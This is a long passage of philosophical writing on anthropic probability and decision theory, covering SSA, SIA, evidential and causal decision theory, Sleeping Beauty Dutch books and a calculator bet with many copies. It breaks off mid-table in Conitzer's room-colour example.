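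Paying for the copying machine in the last section had a partial excuse, because most of those who paid, counting every copy, were in a winning world. Here each world has exactly one decision-maker, and only one in a million of those who pay has won. The figure of 0.999 is a proportion of an odd sample, which you would get by repeatedly picking a world at random, then a person at random within it, and keeping only the players who paid. 99.9% of that sample would come from winning worlds, because in a losing world you would nearly always pick one of the billion other people.

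A follower of CDT keeps her £100, because her choice can't affect the draw. She can use SSA and still refuse.

The player has to promise to create far more people if the world is already populated. If M people in the reference class will exist whatever happens, the last term in the formula becomes (1 − p) × M/(M + N). With ten billion people already in the class, a promise to create another billion raises the chance of a win only from 1 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. To get it back to 0.999, the player would have to promise to create about 10¹⁹ people.

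### Whether this is a power over chance

Adam seems able to summon deer by deciding to. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom argued that SSA doesn't imply he can, because what Adam should predict differs from what would happen if he tried.

Someone outside the reference class could know every objective fact that Adam knows. She isn't one of the first two people, so she would have no reason to think that later people are unlikely, and she would put the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand. At least one of Adam and the outsider is wrong about what will happen, though both may be reasoning well from what they know.

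Bostrom used a simplified version of Lewis's account of counterfactuals to work out what would happen. Suppose that Adam never formed the intention and no deer came. To find out what would have happened if he had formed it, we consider the world in which he does form it and which is otherwise most like the real one in its laws and its history up to that moment. The deer in that world are where they were in the real one, and no law connects them to Adam's plans. So if he had formed the intention, almost certainly no deer would have come.

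Adam can follow this argument but can't use it, because it depends on our knowledge that many people came after him. If he knew that we existed, he would stop expecting a deer. We exist only if he had a child, and if he formed the intention, he had a child only because no deer came.

Bostrom compared Adam's decision to a falling barometer, which is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it. The same goes for UN++. We might have good reason to think the bursts won't happen if we adopt the plan, and we might be able to adopt it, but it doesn't follow that we can stop the bursts. If we don't adopt the plan, it's false that adopting it would have stopped them.

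This may answer the objection that SSA implies Adam has magical powers, but it doesn't help EDT. A follower of EDT chooses acts based on what they are evidence for, so she can accept everything Bostrom says about causes and counterfactuals and still pay for the machine. Bostrom himself noted that non-causal decision theories would recommend the plan to UN++ if a burst would be bad enough.

He thought that CDT might give no clear advice. On some theories of causation, a long enough run of coincidences between the list and the missing bursts would count as causation. UN++ would then be unsure whether it had the power to stop the bursts, and its choice would be evidence about that. If it expected to adopt the plan, it should conclude that it probably had the power, and so adopt the plan. If it expected not to, it should do nothing. A single lottery draw is too short a run to count as causation,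 so CDT's advice is clear in the lottery case.

SSA also implies that someone in the player's position should be surprised to find herself paying. Suppose that, before taking SSA into account, she thinks she is equally likely to pay or refuse. If she pays, either she has won, which is very unlikely, or she is one of the first of a billion people, which is even less likely under SSA. Her confidence that she will pay should therefore be only about one in a million. Bostrom made this point about UN++, and it makes the case look less threatening to SSA. But a follower of EDT considers only how likely she is to win if she pays, and that probability is still 0.999.

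### Betting against known chances

Joe's case raises a different problem, because his confidence in an outcome differs from the chance he knows it has. Lewis's Principal Principle requires, roughly, that your confidence in an outcome match what you take its objective chance to be, unless you have "inadmissible" information, such as a reliable report from the future. Bostrom argued that Joe's knowledge of his own place among all observers is also inadmissible. Objective chances summarise patterns in objective facts, and who you are isn't one of those facts, so someone with this extra information may depart from the chances. On this view, Joe can accept that a 0 has a 10% chance and still be 99.9% confident that he will get one.

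This is consistent, but it is hard to see how the extra information is evidence about the device. A report from the future is useful because its content depends on what happens, but Joe would have existed before the device ran whatever digit it later produced. Someone who uses SSA replies that Joe has learned that he is Joe, when he might have been one of the clones. The case depends on whether he could have been a clone, and anyone who thinks he couldn't will see no reason for him to depart from 10%.

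Defenders of SIA also object that Bostrom's distinction between predictions and counterfactuals makes no difference to how an SSA user behaves. She expects the promise to work before she makes it. If she follows EDT, she will pay for the chance to make it and look for other outcomes to control in the same way. They say that this amounts in practice to believing in telekinesis, and that it counts against SSA even if she never claims to cause anything.

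One-boxers can make this objection without contradicting themselves. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's accuracy links the choice to the contents of the box, but nothing similar links the player's promise to her ticket. Players who make the promise win exactly as often as those who don't.

Armstrong gives a similar case in *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*. A coin has already landed. If it landed heads, there is one of you, and if it landed tails, there are many copies, say a hundred, and you are the last. Under SSA, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of heads, since you were bound to be the last copy if there was only one. You also have a lever that will create 9,999 more copies if the coin landed heads and do nothing if it landed tails. If you pull it, you are one of 10,000 in the heads world and one of 100 in the tails world, so the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of tails.

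A commenter there found results like this weird but thought one could live with them. As a one-boxer, the commenter was used to being accused of believing in backward causation, and added that choices change the probability of past events all the time. If you stretch out your arm in ten minutes, you learn that the past was of a kind that would lead you to do so. That is true, but people who stretch out their arms have such a past more often than people who don't, whereas the coin has landed tails no more often for people who pull the lever than for people who leave it alone.

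### Narrowing the reference class

Another commenter replied to Armstrong that promising to create more copies has no effect if your reference class contains only the copies that existed at the start. Bostrom proposed a repair of this kind and worked it out in the next chapter of the same book, *Observation Selection Theory*.

The chapter applies SSA to observer-moments, which are brief stretches of a person's experience, and lets different moments have different reference classes. Bostrom illustrated this with a version of the Incubator. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one person with a black beard and one with a white beard. If it lands tails, it creates only the one with the black beard. Everyone created spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, when they can see their beard in a mirror. Each person's hour counts as one observer-moment. Bostrom asks what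 someone who sees a black beard should think about the coin.

| Reference class of the moment when he sees it | Share of the class who see a black beard, heads | Share, tails | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All observer-moments | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Only moments of knowing that one's beard is black | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The narrower class also removes the effect in the lottery. Suppose that the player's reference class at the moment of choosing contains only people who don't know whether her ticket has won. The people whom the machine would create don't belong to it, so her share of the class is 1 whether she has won or lost:

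P(win | resolve) = (p × 1) / (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1) = p

EDT then advises her not to pay, as CDT does.

Ordinary updating seems to rule this out. In the dark, you should think your beard is certain to be black if the coin landed tails and has an even chance of being black if it landed heads. When you learn that it is black, it seems that you should become two-thirds confident of tails. *Observation Selection Theory* answers this objection by pointing out that you also lose a piece of information when the lights come on, because you can no longer truly think "this is a moment when I don't know my beard colour". Since your evidence has changed in two ways, the old conditional probabilities need not determine your new probabilities.

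This argument shows only that changing the reference class is permissible, which is all Bostrom claimed. Anyone willing to accept the verdicts about Adam and Joe could keep using the class of all observers.

He also thought that the class could be too narrow. Under the minimal rule, which makes the class as narrow as possible, the promise has no effect. But suppose that the universe is big enough for almost every possible observation to occur somewhere, if only to a few deluded observers. On one theory, most observers see the physical constants that we see, and on another, only a deluded minority see them. Our observation of these constants should favour the first theory, but under the minimal rule it favours neither, because both theories imply that somebody makes that observation.

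A smaller example in the same chapter shows the difficulty. On one theory, three rooms hold two people with black beards and one with a white beard. On the other, they hold one with a black beard and two with white beards. The theories start out equally likely, and you see that your beard is black. It seems you should then favour the first theory by two to one, since two-thirds of the people have black beards if it's true and one-third if it's false. You get this answer only if your reference class includes people with white beards, whereas in the Incubator Bostrom's class has to exclude them. Your beard colour is relevant to the question in both cases, and the main difference between the cases is how many people each hypothesis implies.

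The player can exploit any class wider than the minimal one. Suppose her class is everyone waiting to hear the result of a draw, and her own ticket is red. She can set the machine so that, if she has lost, it creates a billion people who hold blue tickets and are waiting to hear the result of their own draw. She knows she isn't one of them, but they belong to her class, so her chance of having won goes back up to 0.999. Bostrom could put the blue-ticket holders in a separate class because they can infer from their tickets that she lost. But if differences in relevant evidence always put people in separate classes, the people with black beards and the people with white beards in the three rooms must also be in separate classes, and the two-to-one answer no longer follows.

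So this repair can give EDT the right advice about any one promise, but it needs a better reason for drawing the class as it does than "otherwise she would pay".

### Adopting SIA

The other repair leaves the reference class as wide as you like and adds SIA. If the player sets up the machine and has lost, the world contains N + 1 times as many observers, and under SIA this makes her existence N + 1 times as likely. Under SSA, her chance of being the player in such a world is one in N + 1. The weights are then:

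- won: p × 1 × 1 = p
- lost: (1 − p) × (N + 1) × 1/(N + 1) = 1 − p

P(win | resolve) = p / (p + 1 − p) = p

The promise has no effect, however many people the player promises to create. Adam's probability returns to one in ten thousand and Joe's to 10%, and under EDT the player should keep her £100. In the Incubator, the probability of heads is 100/101 while you are still inside your cell, because there are a hundred people you could be if the coin landed heads. It falls to 1/2 when you see that you are in cell 1.

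Bostrom rejected SIA because of what it implies before you learn which person you are. In his example of the presumptuous philosopher, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, which are equally likely on the physical evidence. According to T1, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and according to T2, a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will settle the matter. A philosopher tells them not to bother. Under SIA, and supposing that all these observers are people he might be for all he knows, the weights are:

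- T1: 1/2 × 10²⁴
- T2: 1/2 × 10³⁶

T2 is therefore a trillion times more likely than T1. If the physicists run the experiment anyway and it favours T1 by a thousand to one, the philosopher should still think T2 is a billion times more likely. Bostrom saw no relevant difference between this philosopher and someone in an Incubator cell who is 100/101 confident of heads.

SSA can be just as presumptuous. Suppose both theories put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and all other observers can tell they are somewhere else. Only people on Earth have our evidence, and both theories predict the same number of them, so under SIA the theories remain equally likely and the physicists should run their experiment. Under SSA with a wide reference class, we are a trillion times rarer among observers if T2 is true, so T1 is a trillion times more likely.

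The philosopher also has a defence that Adam lacks. If there were many universes of each kind, nearly everyone who wondered which kind they lived in would live in one like T2, so nearly everyone who followed SIA would be right. But of the Adams who form the intention and wait for a deer, only one in ten thousand gets one. A critic can reply that there is only one universe, so the imagined majority may not exist.

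*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, which defends SIA, goes further and argues that every rival view must accept the doomsday argument, along with stranger conclusions. The Incubator shows part of the reason. If your confidence in heads is 1/2 before you learn which cell you are in, ordinary updating lowers it to 1/101 when you learn that you are in cell 1. To end up at 1/2 by ordinary updating, you have to start at 100/101, as SIA requires. Bostrom avoids both starting at 100/101 and ending at 1/101 by giving up ordinary updating when the lights come on.

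SIA has a further problem when there is no limit to how many people a theory can posit. Suppose a series of theories have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and posit 4, 16, 64 and so on people with your evidence. The SIA weights are 2, 4, 8 and so on, which add up to infinity, so you can't turn them into probabilities. A commenter on *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* objected to SIA on these grounds, since for any theory there is another with vastly more copies of the same universe. Expected utility has a similar problem if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, so the problem may not be unique to SIA.

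Adopting SIA also creates problems for the choices of someone who follows EDT. She no longer pays to have people created if she loses, because those people wouldn't share her evidence. But she will pay for the machine from the last section, because the copies it makes do share her evidence. When those copies bet as she does, SIA can lead her to count them twice.

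## Betting too boldly because copies bet too

In the lottery cases, the player could affect how many people would exist. A follower of EDT can also go wrong when the number of copies is fixed and her choice gives her no evidence about the question she is betting on.

The simplest example is the researcher Paul Christiano's calculator bet, which *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses at length. You have no idea whether a mathematical statement X is true, so you give it a probability of 1/2. You check it on a calculator that randomly shows the wrong answer 1% of the time. It shows "true", so your confidence in X rises to 99%. Someone then offers you a bet in which you win $1 if X is true and lose $1,000 if it is false. For you alone, the bet is worth 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01, so you should refuse. You would break even if you risked $99 instead of $1,000.

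Now suppose that the universe is big enough to contain N copies of you, each checking X on a separate calculator. About 99% of them see the right answer, whichever it is. Those who see "true" all get the same offer and choose as you do, and you care about their winnings as much as your own. If you update on what your calculator shows and then apply EDT, you get:

| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
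| Your confidence after seeing "true" | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Copies who see "true" | 0.99N | 0.01N |
| Their total winnings if they accept | +$0.99N | −$10N |
| Confidence × winnings | +$0.98N | −$0.10N |

Accepting is worth about +$0.88N and refusing is worth nothing, so you accept. You would even risk up to $9,801 to win $1. Those odds, 0.99² to 0.01², would normally be break-even for someone about 99.99% sure of X.

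People who bet this way lose money. Suppose that 100 copies check two statements, one true and one false, and accept the bet whenever they see "true". 99 copies see "true" for the true statement and win $1 each. One copy sees "true" for the false statement and loses $1,000, so together they lose $901.

You have used the calculator's evidence twice, once to raise your confidence in X from 50% to 99%, and again to work out that 99 times as many copies would take the bet if X were true. Either step alone gives the right odds. If you update but count only your own winnings, the bet is worth −$9.01. If you keep your confidence in X at 50% and count every copy's winnings, it is worth ½ × $0.99N − ½ × $10N, or about −$4.50N. Both ways, you break even when the possible loss is $99.

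SIA and wide-reference-class SSA give the same answer, 99%, because there are N copies whether X is true or false. Minimal-reference-class SSA does give the right odds, because it leaves the probability of X at 1/2.

### What the bet depends on

The result needs several assumptions:

- You care about the copies' total winnings, and each extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last.
- There are many copies, and X is either true for all of them or false for all of them.
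- Your choice is evidence of what the copies who saw "true" will do, but not of what the copies who saw "false" will do.
- You treat uncertainty about mathematics like uncertainty about a coin.
- You update before you compare the acts.

The example uses mathematics mainly so that X is true for all the copies or false for all of them. Suppose instead that each copy tosses her own coin and uses a 99% reliable detector to check whether it landed heads. About half the copies see "heads", and 99% of those are right. A bet on heads at the same stakes is worth N/2 × −$9.01, so you refuse it. The double counting arises only when the copies bet on a fact they all share, such as a theorem or a law of physics.

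The effect persists even if your choice is only weak evidence about what the copies will do. Suppose there are a million of them, and each copy who saw "true" is only one percentage point likelier to accept if you accept. If you accept, you should then expect about 9,901 more acceptances, including your own, than if you decline when X is true, and about 101 more when X is false. You would still risk about $9,700 to win $1. The effect disappears only if your choice is almost no evidence about the others' choices, or if you hardly care what happens to them.

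The third assumption is easier to question. Suppose that the copies who saw "false" get a matching bet on X being false, and you think they will accept theirs if you accept yours. Then, whether X is true or false, 99% of the copies win $1 and 1% lose $1,000, for a total of −$9.01N, so you refuse even though you have updated. This answers that version of the bet well, but it doesn't help if the copies who saw "false" get no offer, because then they have no losses to count.

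### Whether the odds could be right

Finnveden, in *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*, finds cases like this more worrying than most puzzles about EDT. They require no strange predictor and no change in the agent's values. Someone makes an ordinary bet on fallible evidence, and if the universe is large enough, copies of that person are already making the same bet. To Finnveden, the mistakes look like "dumb and surely-avoidable accounting errors".

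A participant in that discussion replied that the odds are correct, and compared the bet to a case in which only one person checks X. If her calculator shows the right answer, there is a 99% chance that someone will then make N clones of her. If it shows the wrong one, the chance is 1%. In this case she should accept odds of 9,801 to 1, because seeing "true" is evidence both that X is true and that she will probably have many clones who will win along with her. The participant thought that people sense a mistake in the original bet only because the same figure of 99% appears in both steps.

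Finnveden answered that the best odds to commit to beforehand differ between the two cases. If X is true in 10,000 of 20,000 universes, then in the cloning case a group of clones who saw "true" appears in 9,801 of those 10,000. Such a group appears in only one of the universes where X is false, because there the calculator and then the cloning machine both have to do something unlikely. So if these groups bet on X, 9,801 win for each one that loses.

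In Christiano's case, every universe contains people who saw "true". They make up 99% of the copies in universes where X is true and 1% in universes where it is false, so only 99 copies win for each one that loses. The calculators' error rate is the only source of chance, and it can't justify two separate factors of 99.

The same participant thought that updating with SIA as well would push the odds to nearly a million to one. Under the definition of SIA usually used in this literature, that would count the evidence a third time, because SIA's weights of 0.99N and 0.01N already raise the probability of X from 50% to 99%. Finnveden made a similar point, that every update on an observation is an anthropic update.

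The participants also disagreed about whether EDT goes wrong because it recommends managing the news. One was comfortable with the calculator bet but not with paying for copies after a lottery win, and noted that functional decision theory seems to avoid paying for the copies. But accepting the calculator bet isn't managing the news, because it doesn't make X more likely. Someone who updated and then used functional decision theory would make the same mistake with the calculator, since she too would treat all the matching copies as choosing together.

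### A sure loss for Sleeping Beauty

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, describes a case with a similar mistake involving only one person, one coin and two bets. This may seem a better test of intuitions about money than an enormous universe.

A bookmaker offers Beauty the first bet on Sunday and the second each time she wakes. Briggs wrote the payoffs with a small sweetener, ε, to make each bet slightly attractive. With ε at 10 cents, they are:

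| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$15.20 | −$14.90 |
| Waking bet, each time | −$19.90 | +$5.10 |
| Number of times she wakes | 1 | 2 |
| Total if she accepts every bet | −$4.70 | −$4.70 |

On Sunday the first bet is worth ½ × $15.20 − ½ × $14.90 = $0.15, so she accepts. Suppose that she is a thirder who follows EDT, and is certain that she will choose alike at both awakenings if there are two. On waking, she values the second bet at:

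⅓ × (−$19.90) + ⅔ × (2 × $5.10) ≈ $0.17

She accepts again and ends up $4.70 poorer however the coin landed. In general the loss is $5 − 3ε, which approaches $5 as the sweetener shrinks.

She counts the extra awakening twice, once because it makes her consider tails twice as likely as heads, and again because it doubles what she wins on tails. So she will accept odds of up to 4 to 1 on tails, when only 2 to 1 would break even over many runs. In a thousand runs, the waking bet alone would lose her about 500 × $19.90 and win her 1,000 × $5.10, a net loss of $4,850. Adding the Sunday bet makes her lose money in every run, rather than only on average.

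A thirder who follows CDT would count a single win of $5.10, value the waking bet at −$3.23, and refuse. A halfer who follows EDT would count both wins but give tails a probability of only 1/2, so she would value it at −$4.85 and refuse too. Briggs proved that neither of them is open to a Dutch book, given three assumptions:

- Beauty bets the same way at awakenings she can't tell apart.
- Accepting a bet is no evidence about what the bet is on.
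- Accepting a bet causes no gains or losses beyond the stated payoffs.

Briggs concluded that followers of CDT should be thirders and followers of EDT should be halfers. Conitzer later found a counterexample to pairing EDT with halfing, in which Beauty's choice is also evidence about what she would do if she had different but symmetric information.

Briggs counts a set of bets as a Dutch book only if the agent would take them even when she knows how the bookmaker will offer them. Joseph Halpern had earlier proposed a book against thirders that breaks this rule, because it guarantees Beauty a loss only if the bookmaker misleads her. Leaving out the sweeteners, she wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails in a bet on Sunday, then loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails in a bet on Monday. If she knows that the bookmaker offers the second bet only on Monday, she can infer from the offer that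 it is Monday, so her confidence in heads returns to 1/2 and she refuses. If he offers it at every awakening, she finishes $5 ahead on tails.

In Briggs's own Dutch book, the bookmaker makes the same offer at every awakening, and Beauty knows that he will. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had suggested putting the bookmaker to sleep and waking him on the same schedule as Beauty, so that he doesn't know what day it is either.

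### Committing before the bet

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accepts that an updating follower of EDT would take both of Briggs's bets, but argues that this is not a mistake. The paper opposes what it calls pragmatism about anthropics, the view that you should adopt a rule for updating only if the choices you make with it meet the standards of good decision-making, such as avoiding Dutch books.

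He first argues that EDT ranks only available acts. If Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will compare taking the Sunday bet alone, worth $0.15, with taking every bet, which loses $4.70, and commit to refusing the waking bet. If she cannot commit, she wakes up with a different choice and different beliefs, and accepting is then the best available act. Someone might ask in what sense she holds her waking beliefs if she would have bound herself not to act on them. He answers that she acts on them whenever she has a decision to make, and that a commitment leaves her with no decision.

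This means Beauty isn't contradicting herself, but it also means that once she has taken the Sunday bet, she would pay up to $4.85 to have someone prevent her from accepting the next one. A thirder who follows CDT would pay nothing, because she is going to refuse anyway.

You also have to commit before you see the evidence. Before looking at your calculator, you can see that accepting the bet when it shows "true" would cost the copies about $4.50N on average, so you would resolve to refuse. But people learn much of what they know before they have thought about any bet. They could cover such cases only with a standing resolution to follow whatever policy looks best from some earlier point of view, which is updateless choice.

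It is unclear how far back that point of view should be. In the essay's comments, the author said that a person who makes such a resolution should use the beliefs she has at that moment, including everything she has learned by then. A commenter imagined someone who resolves today that, once he is sure the theory is correct, he will treat today's beliefs as fixed. Once sure, he might notice that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had heard of the idea, and wonder why he shouldn't use his beliefs from that age. The author replied that no earlier self had in fact bound him, and that from his present point of view there was no mistake to correct.

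That answer is consistent, but it implies that two people with the same evidence may now have to bet differently because one of them read about the problem a year earlier.

### Judging from Sunday or from the awakening

The author's second point is that Beauty need not choose as she would have on Sunday once she is no longer in that position. When she wakes, only one of the two possible results of the coin toss is real, and he sees no reason for her to keep weighing both as she did on Sunday. He thinks she should act on how likely each world is given what she now knows, and on what she can infer from her choice about her other awakening. He grants that someone may hold as a basic principle that choices must be optimal ex ante, but then the argument rests on that principle, and the Dutch book adds little to it.

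Beauty's position on waking partly supports him. She remembers the Sunday bet and can work out that accepting the new one will leave her exactly $4.70 down. If she refuses, she has a 1/3 probability of being $15.20 up and a 2/3 probability of being $14.90 down, an average loss of $4.87. From her point of view, accepting cuts her losses on a Sunday bet that has probably gone wrong.

The 2/3 in that calculation is doubtful. It is the right proportion if you count awakenings, but each run produces only one final balance. In a thousand runs in which Beauty accepts the waking bet, there are 1,500 awakenings. If you write the run's total from that bet beside each awakening, the entries average about +$0.17. But the entry of +$10.20 for each tails run appears twice, although the bookmaker pays that sum only once. Beauty can avoid this double counting by pairing the 2/3 with the $5.10 from one awakening,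 as a thirder who follows CDT does, or by pairing a probability of 1/2 with the $10.20 from the whole run.

A commenter on the essay compared the mistake to adding red twice when mixing purple paint. One school adds the red before the blue, and another adds it after. Both get purple, and there may be good arguments for each order, but that is no reason to add red both times. Similarly, you can account for the second awakening by raising the probability of tails, as SIA does, or by raising the payoff, as EDT does, but doing both counts it twice.

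The author replied that SIA and EDT have different purposes, since SIA is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do given those beliefs. He also asked by what standard the usual odds are correct. He rejected the standard of what looks best ex ante, and if the standard is the frequency of awakenings, he didn't see why a decision should count them only once. For the commenter, correct odds were simply the ones that systematically lead to winning.

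The calculator bet gives that standard some support without appealing to unreal worlds. Suppose that you and your copies check a thousand statements, half of them true, and accept the bet every time you see "true". Each of you takes about 500 bets, winning about 495 and losing about five, so nearly everyone ends up about $4,500 poorer. These losses all happen in the actual world, which contains both the true statements and the false ones, so the argument doesn't require imagining that a coin landed differently.

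A defender can reply that a sensible follower of EDT would refuse the bet. Her choice about one statement is evidence of how she and her copies will choose about all thousand, including the ones where they see "true" and are wrong, and she would count those bets too. This reply works when there is such a series of bets, but it makes her treatment of a single bet look worse, because she would refuse each of a thousand similar bets but accept the same bet if it came alone.

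### Beliefs that depend on what one values

The paper's third point is about where beliefs get their justification. Suppose EDT followers should avoid these losses by not updating, while CDT followers should update as usual. Then someone unsure which decision theory is right would have to adjust her beliefs to match. A Beauty evenly split between the two might need a confidence in heads of about 5/12, halfway between 1/3 and 1/2, although her doubts about decision theory have nothing to do with the coin.

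Her belief about X, a mathematical claim, would also depend on her values. A selfish person can update on the calculator and still bet sensibly, because she ignores her copies' winnings. If she came to care about her copies, she would have to go back to thinking that X was only 50% likely.

Christiano's side can soften this by distinguishing two things that people call belief. An altruist who keeps her probability for X at 1/2 but counts everyone's winnings bets at 99 to 1, as would an ordinary person who was 99% sure of X. If "belief" means the odds at which someone bets, she believes X to a degree of 99%, and the 1/2 is only a step in her calculation. The author prefers to treat beliefs as basic. He asks whether someone who made only one decision in their whole life, with no bookmakers and no long run, would have no reason to believe one thing rather than another. He also finds it odd to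 use simplicity to choose between starting probabilities but forbid using any such principle to choose between rules for updating them.

Briggs offered another way to link belief to decision theory, using accuracy in place of money. Suppose that Beauty wants her confidence in heads, x, to be as close to the truth as possible, and takes the squared distance between them as her penalty. If she adds up the penalties from all her awakenings, the expected total is:

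½(1 − x)² + ½ × 2x²

This is lowest at x = 1/3. If she averages the penalties within each run, the 2 disappears and the lowest point is x = 1/2. Briggs argued that followers of CDT should use the total, because an inaccurate belief at one awakening doesn't cause inaccuracy at another, and that followers of EDT should use the average, because an inaccurate belief at one awakening is evidence of the same inaccuracy at the other.

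This explains why the two theories might support different beliefs, but it assumes that people should judge a belief as they would judge an act, by what it causes or what it is evidence for. Someone who thinks that evidence alone should settle beliefs has no reason to accept that assumption. Briggs also argued for thirding without appealing to bets or penalties, on the grounds that adding irrelevant details to the description of the possible worlds can sharply change a halfer's confidence.

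A later essay, *How to not do decision theory backwards*, objects more generally to choosing which act to recommend first and then looking for principles that support it. The purple-paint commenter agreed that it is bizarre to fit beliefs to a decision theory, but argued that if updating and EDT each look reasonable and together produce a sure loss, at least one of them is wrong, and the author should find out which instead of accepting the loss.

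The author replied that he had given independent reasons for updating, which start from the idea that a first-person perspective is equally likely to belong to any observer in a world. The commenter said that the author had merely assumed this. Even if the author is right about it, and we shouldn't change our beliefs to suit a decision theory, that defends only the updating. Someone who is sure of her probabilities and still dislikes the bets can give up EDT.

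Finnveden, who is sympathetic to EDT, feels this pressure. An EDT follower who updates on evidence probably accepts Dutch books that a CDT follower would avoid, and so sometimes does worse. Finnveden could avoid them by acting on fixed starting probabilities, but he has a better sense of his current beliefs than of what those probabilities would be.

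## Halfer updating and the bet that still defeats it

The losses in the last section came from counting copies twice, once in a probability and once in a payoff. A follower of EDT has to count them in the payoff, because her choice is evidence of what they choose. If she wants to keep EDT, she can stop counting them in the probability by using minimal-reference-class SSA, which does not weight worlds by how many people in them share her evidence.

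In all the cases so far, somebody has her evidence whichever way the question turns out, so her probabilities stay where they started:

| Case | Probability she uses | News value of accepting or paying | News value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briggs's waking bet | heads: 1/2 | ½ × (−$19.90) + ½ × $10.20 = −$4.85 | $0 |
| Calculator bet, N copies | X is true: 1/2 | ½ × $0.99N − ½ × $10N ≈ −$4.50N | $0 |
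| Machine that copies her if her ticket has won | a win: one in a million | £1 − £100 = −£99 | £1 |
| Promise to create people if her ticket has lost | a win: one in a million | £1 − £100 = −£99 | £1 |

She refuses all four, and on the calculator bet her limit is back to 99 to 1.

Some halfers lack this protection. Someone who applies SSA to Beauty's awakenings also gives heads 1/2 on waking, but moves to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. Kai Draper and Joel Pust, whose argument Conitzer reports, found a Dutch book that exploits this change. For example, a bookmaker could offer her a Sunday bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. On Monday he tells her what day it is and offers a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. She considers both bets fair, so a small sweetener would get her to accept them, and she ends up about $5 poorer however the coin landed. EDT can't prevent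 the loss, because he makes the second offer only once. Under the minimal rule, she still gives heads 1/2 after learning that it is Monday, so she values the second bet at −$5 and refuses it.

### Why the beliefs fit the best plan

The table is an instance of a general result by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who built on work by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) restates it for games in which a single player may forget what she has done. A situation is a set of moments that she can't tell apart. Her policy gives a probability to each act in each situation. A history is one complete way the game could go.

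When she finds herself in situation I, she uses a rule called generalised double halving, which is the minimal rule written for games. The probability of a history z is:

Pr(z | I) = Pr(z) / Pr(she reaches I at least once), if z passes through I, and 0 otherwise

A history that passes through I a hundred times gets no more weight than one that passes through it once. To compare acts using EDT, the agent supposes, for each act, that she does it on every visit to I, and works out the average payoff of the histories that pass through I.

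The ranking she gets is the one she would have given before the game began, for three reasons:

- Whether she ever reaches I depends on what happens before she first acts there. The probability in the denominator is therefore the same for every act she could consider, and dividing by it can't change the ranking.
- Histories that never pass through I have the same probabilities and payoffs whatever she would have done there. Adding them back adds the same amount to the value of every act.
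- Once they are back, the total is simply the value of her whole policy as judged at the start.

So if she follows the policy that is best ex ante, EDT will never give her a reason to depart from it.

She may not find that policy, though. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a player wins 5 if she goes left, then right, then chooses X. She wins 1 if she goes right at once and then chooses Y, and otherwise she wins nothing. She can't tell her first choice of direction from her second. If her policy is to go right and choose Y, she wins 1, and she can't do better by changing only how she chooses a direction or only her choice of Y. But if she tossed a coin each time she chose a direction and always chose X, she would average ½ × ½ × 5 = 1.25. To switch to that policy, she would have to change what she does in two different situations together, and the theorem only covers changes to one.

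### The two conditions

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* picks out two conditions that the proof needs:

- The people who act as you do are exactly the people who have your evidence.
- You value their payoffs as much as your own.

Both hold automatically in a game with one forgetful player. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that choices in this setting are linked only through exact copies. A predictor fits this setting only if she forecasts by running such a copy.

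The essay gives an example in which the conditions fail because people with the same evidence don't act alike, or don't care about each other. Ten people close their eyes. God picks one of them at random and then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he puts a red jacket on that person, and if tails, on everybody. He offers each person in a jacket a bet. The essay doesn't specify the size of the prize, so here the bet wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails.

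Beforehand, each person has a 1/20 chance of winning $5 and a 1/2 chance of losing $1, for an expected value of −$0.25, so you would want to refuse the bet. Then you open your eyes and see that you are wearing a jacket. Under the minimal rule, the probability of heads stays at 1/2, because someone was going to be in your position either way. If you care only about your own money, the bet now looks worth ½ × $5 − ½ × $1 = $2, so you accept. A selfish person who used SIA would do better. One person has this evidence if the coin landed heads and ten do if it landed tails, so she gives heads a probability of 1/11, values the bet at about −$0.45, and refuses.

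If you were certain that the others would choose as you do, and cared about them as much as yourself, you would count ten losses on tails. The bet would then be worth ½ × $5 − ½ × $10 = −$2.50, and you would refuse, as the theorem implies. In between, the value of the bet depends on c, the strength of the link between your choice and theirs, and v, how far you value their money as your own:

½ × $5 − ½ × $1 × (1 + 9cv)

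You make the wrong choice whenever c × v is below 4/9. The minimal rule leaves the other nine out of your probabilities because you are supposed to count them in your payoffs. If you don't, you leave them out of the decision entirely.

According to the essay, there is no known peer-reviewed case of this kind. The opposite failure, in which people act alike without having the same evidence, has been in print since 2015.

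### White, black and grey rooms

In Conitzer's example, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, with her memory erased in between. Two fair coins determine the room colours. The first has a white side and a black side, and sets the colour of Monday's room. The second has a grey side and a side marked "opposite". If it lands grey, Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands opposite, Tuesday's room is black if Monday's was white and white if Monday's was black. Beauty knows all this, and when she wakes she sees the room's colour, which is her only clue to the day.

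A bookmaker offers her two bets:

- On Sunday, a bet that costs $20 and pays $42 if the second coin lands grey.
- At each awakening in a white or black room, a bet that costs $24 and pays $33 if the second coin landed opposite. He offers nothing in a grey room.

The four combinations of coins are equally likely. If she accepts every bet, her gains and losses are:

| | White, grey | White, opposite | Black, opposite | Black, grey |
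|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's room | white | white | black | black |
| Tuesday's room | grey | black | white | grey |
| Sunday bet | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
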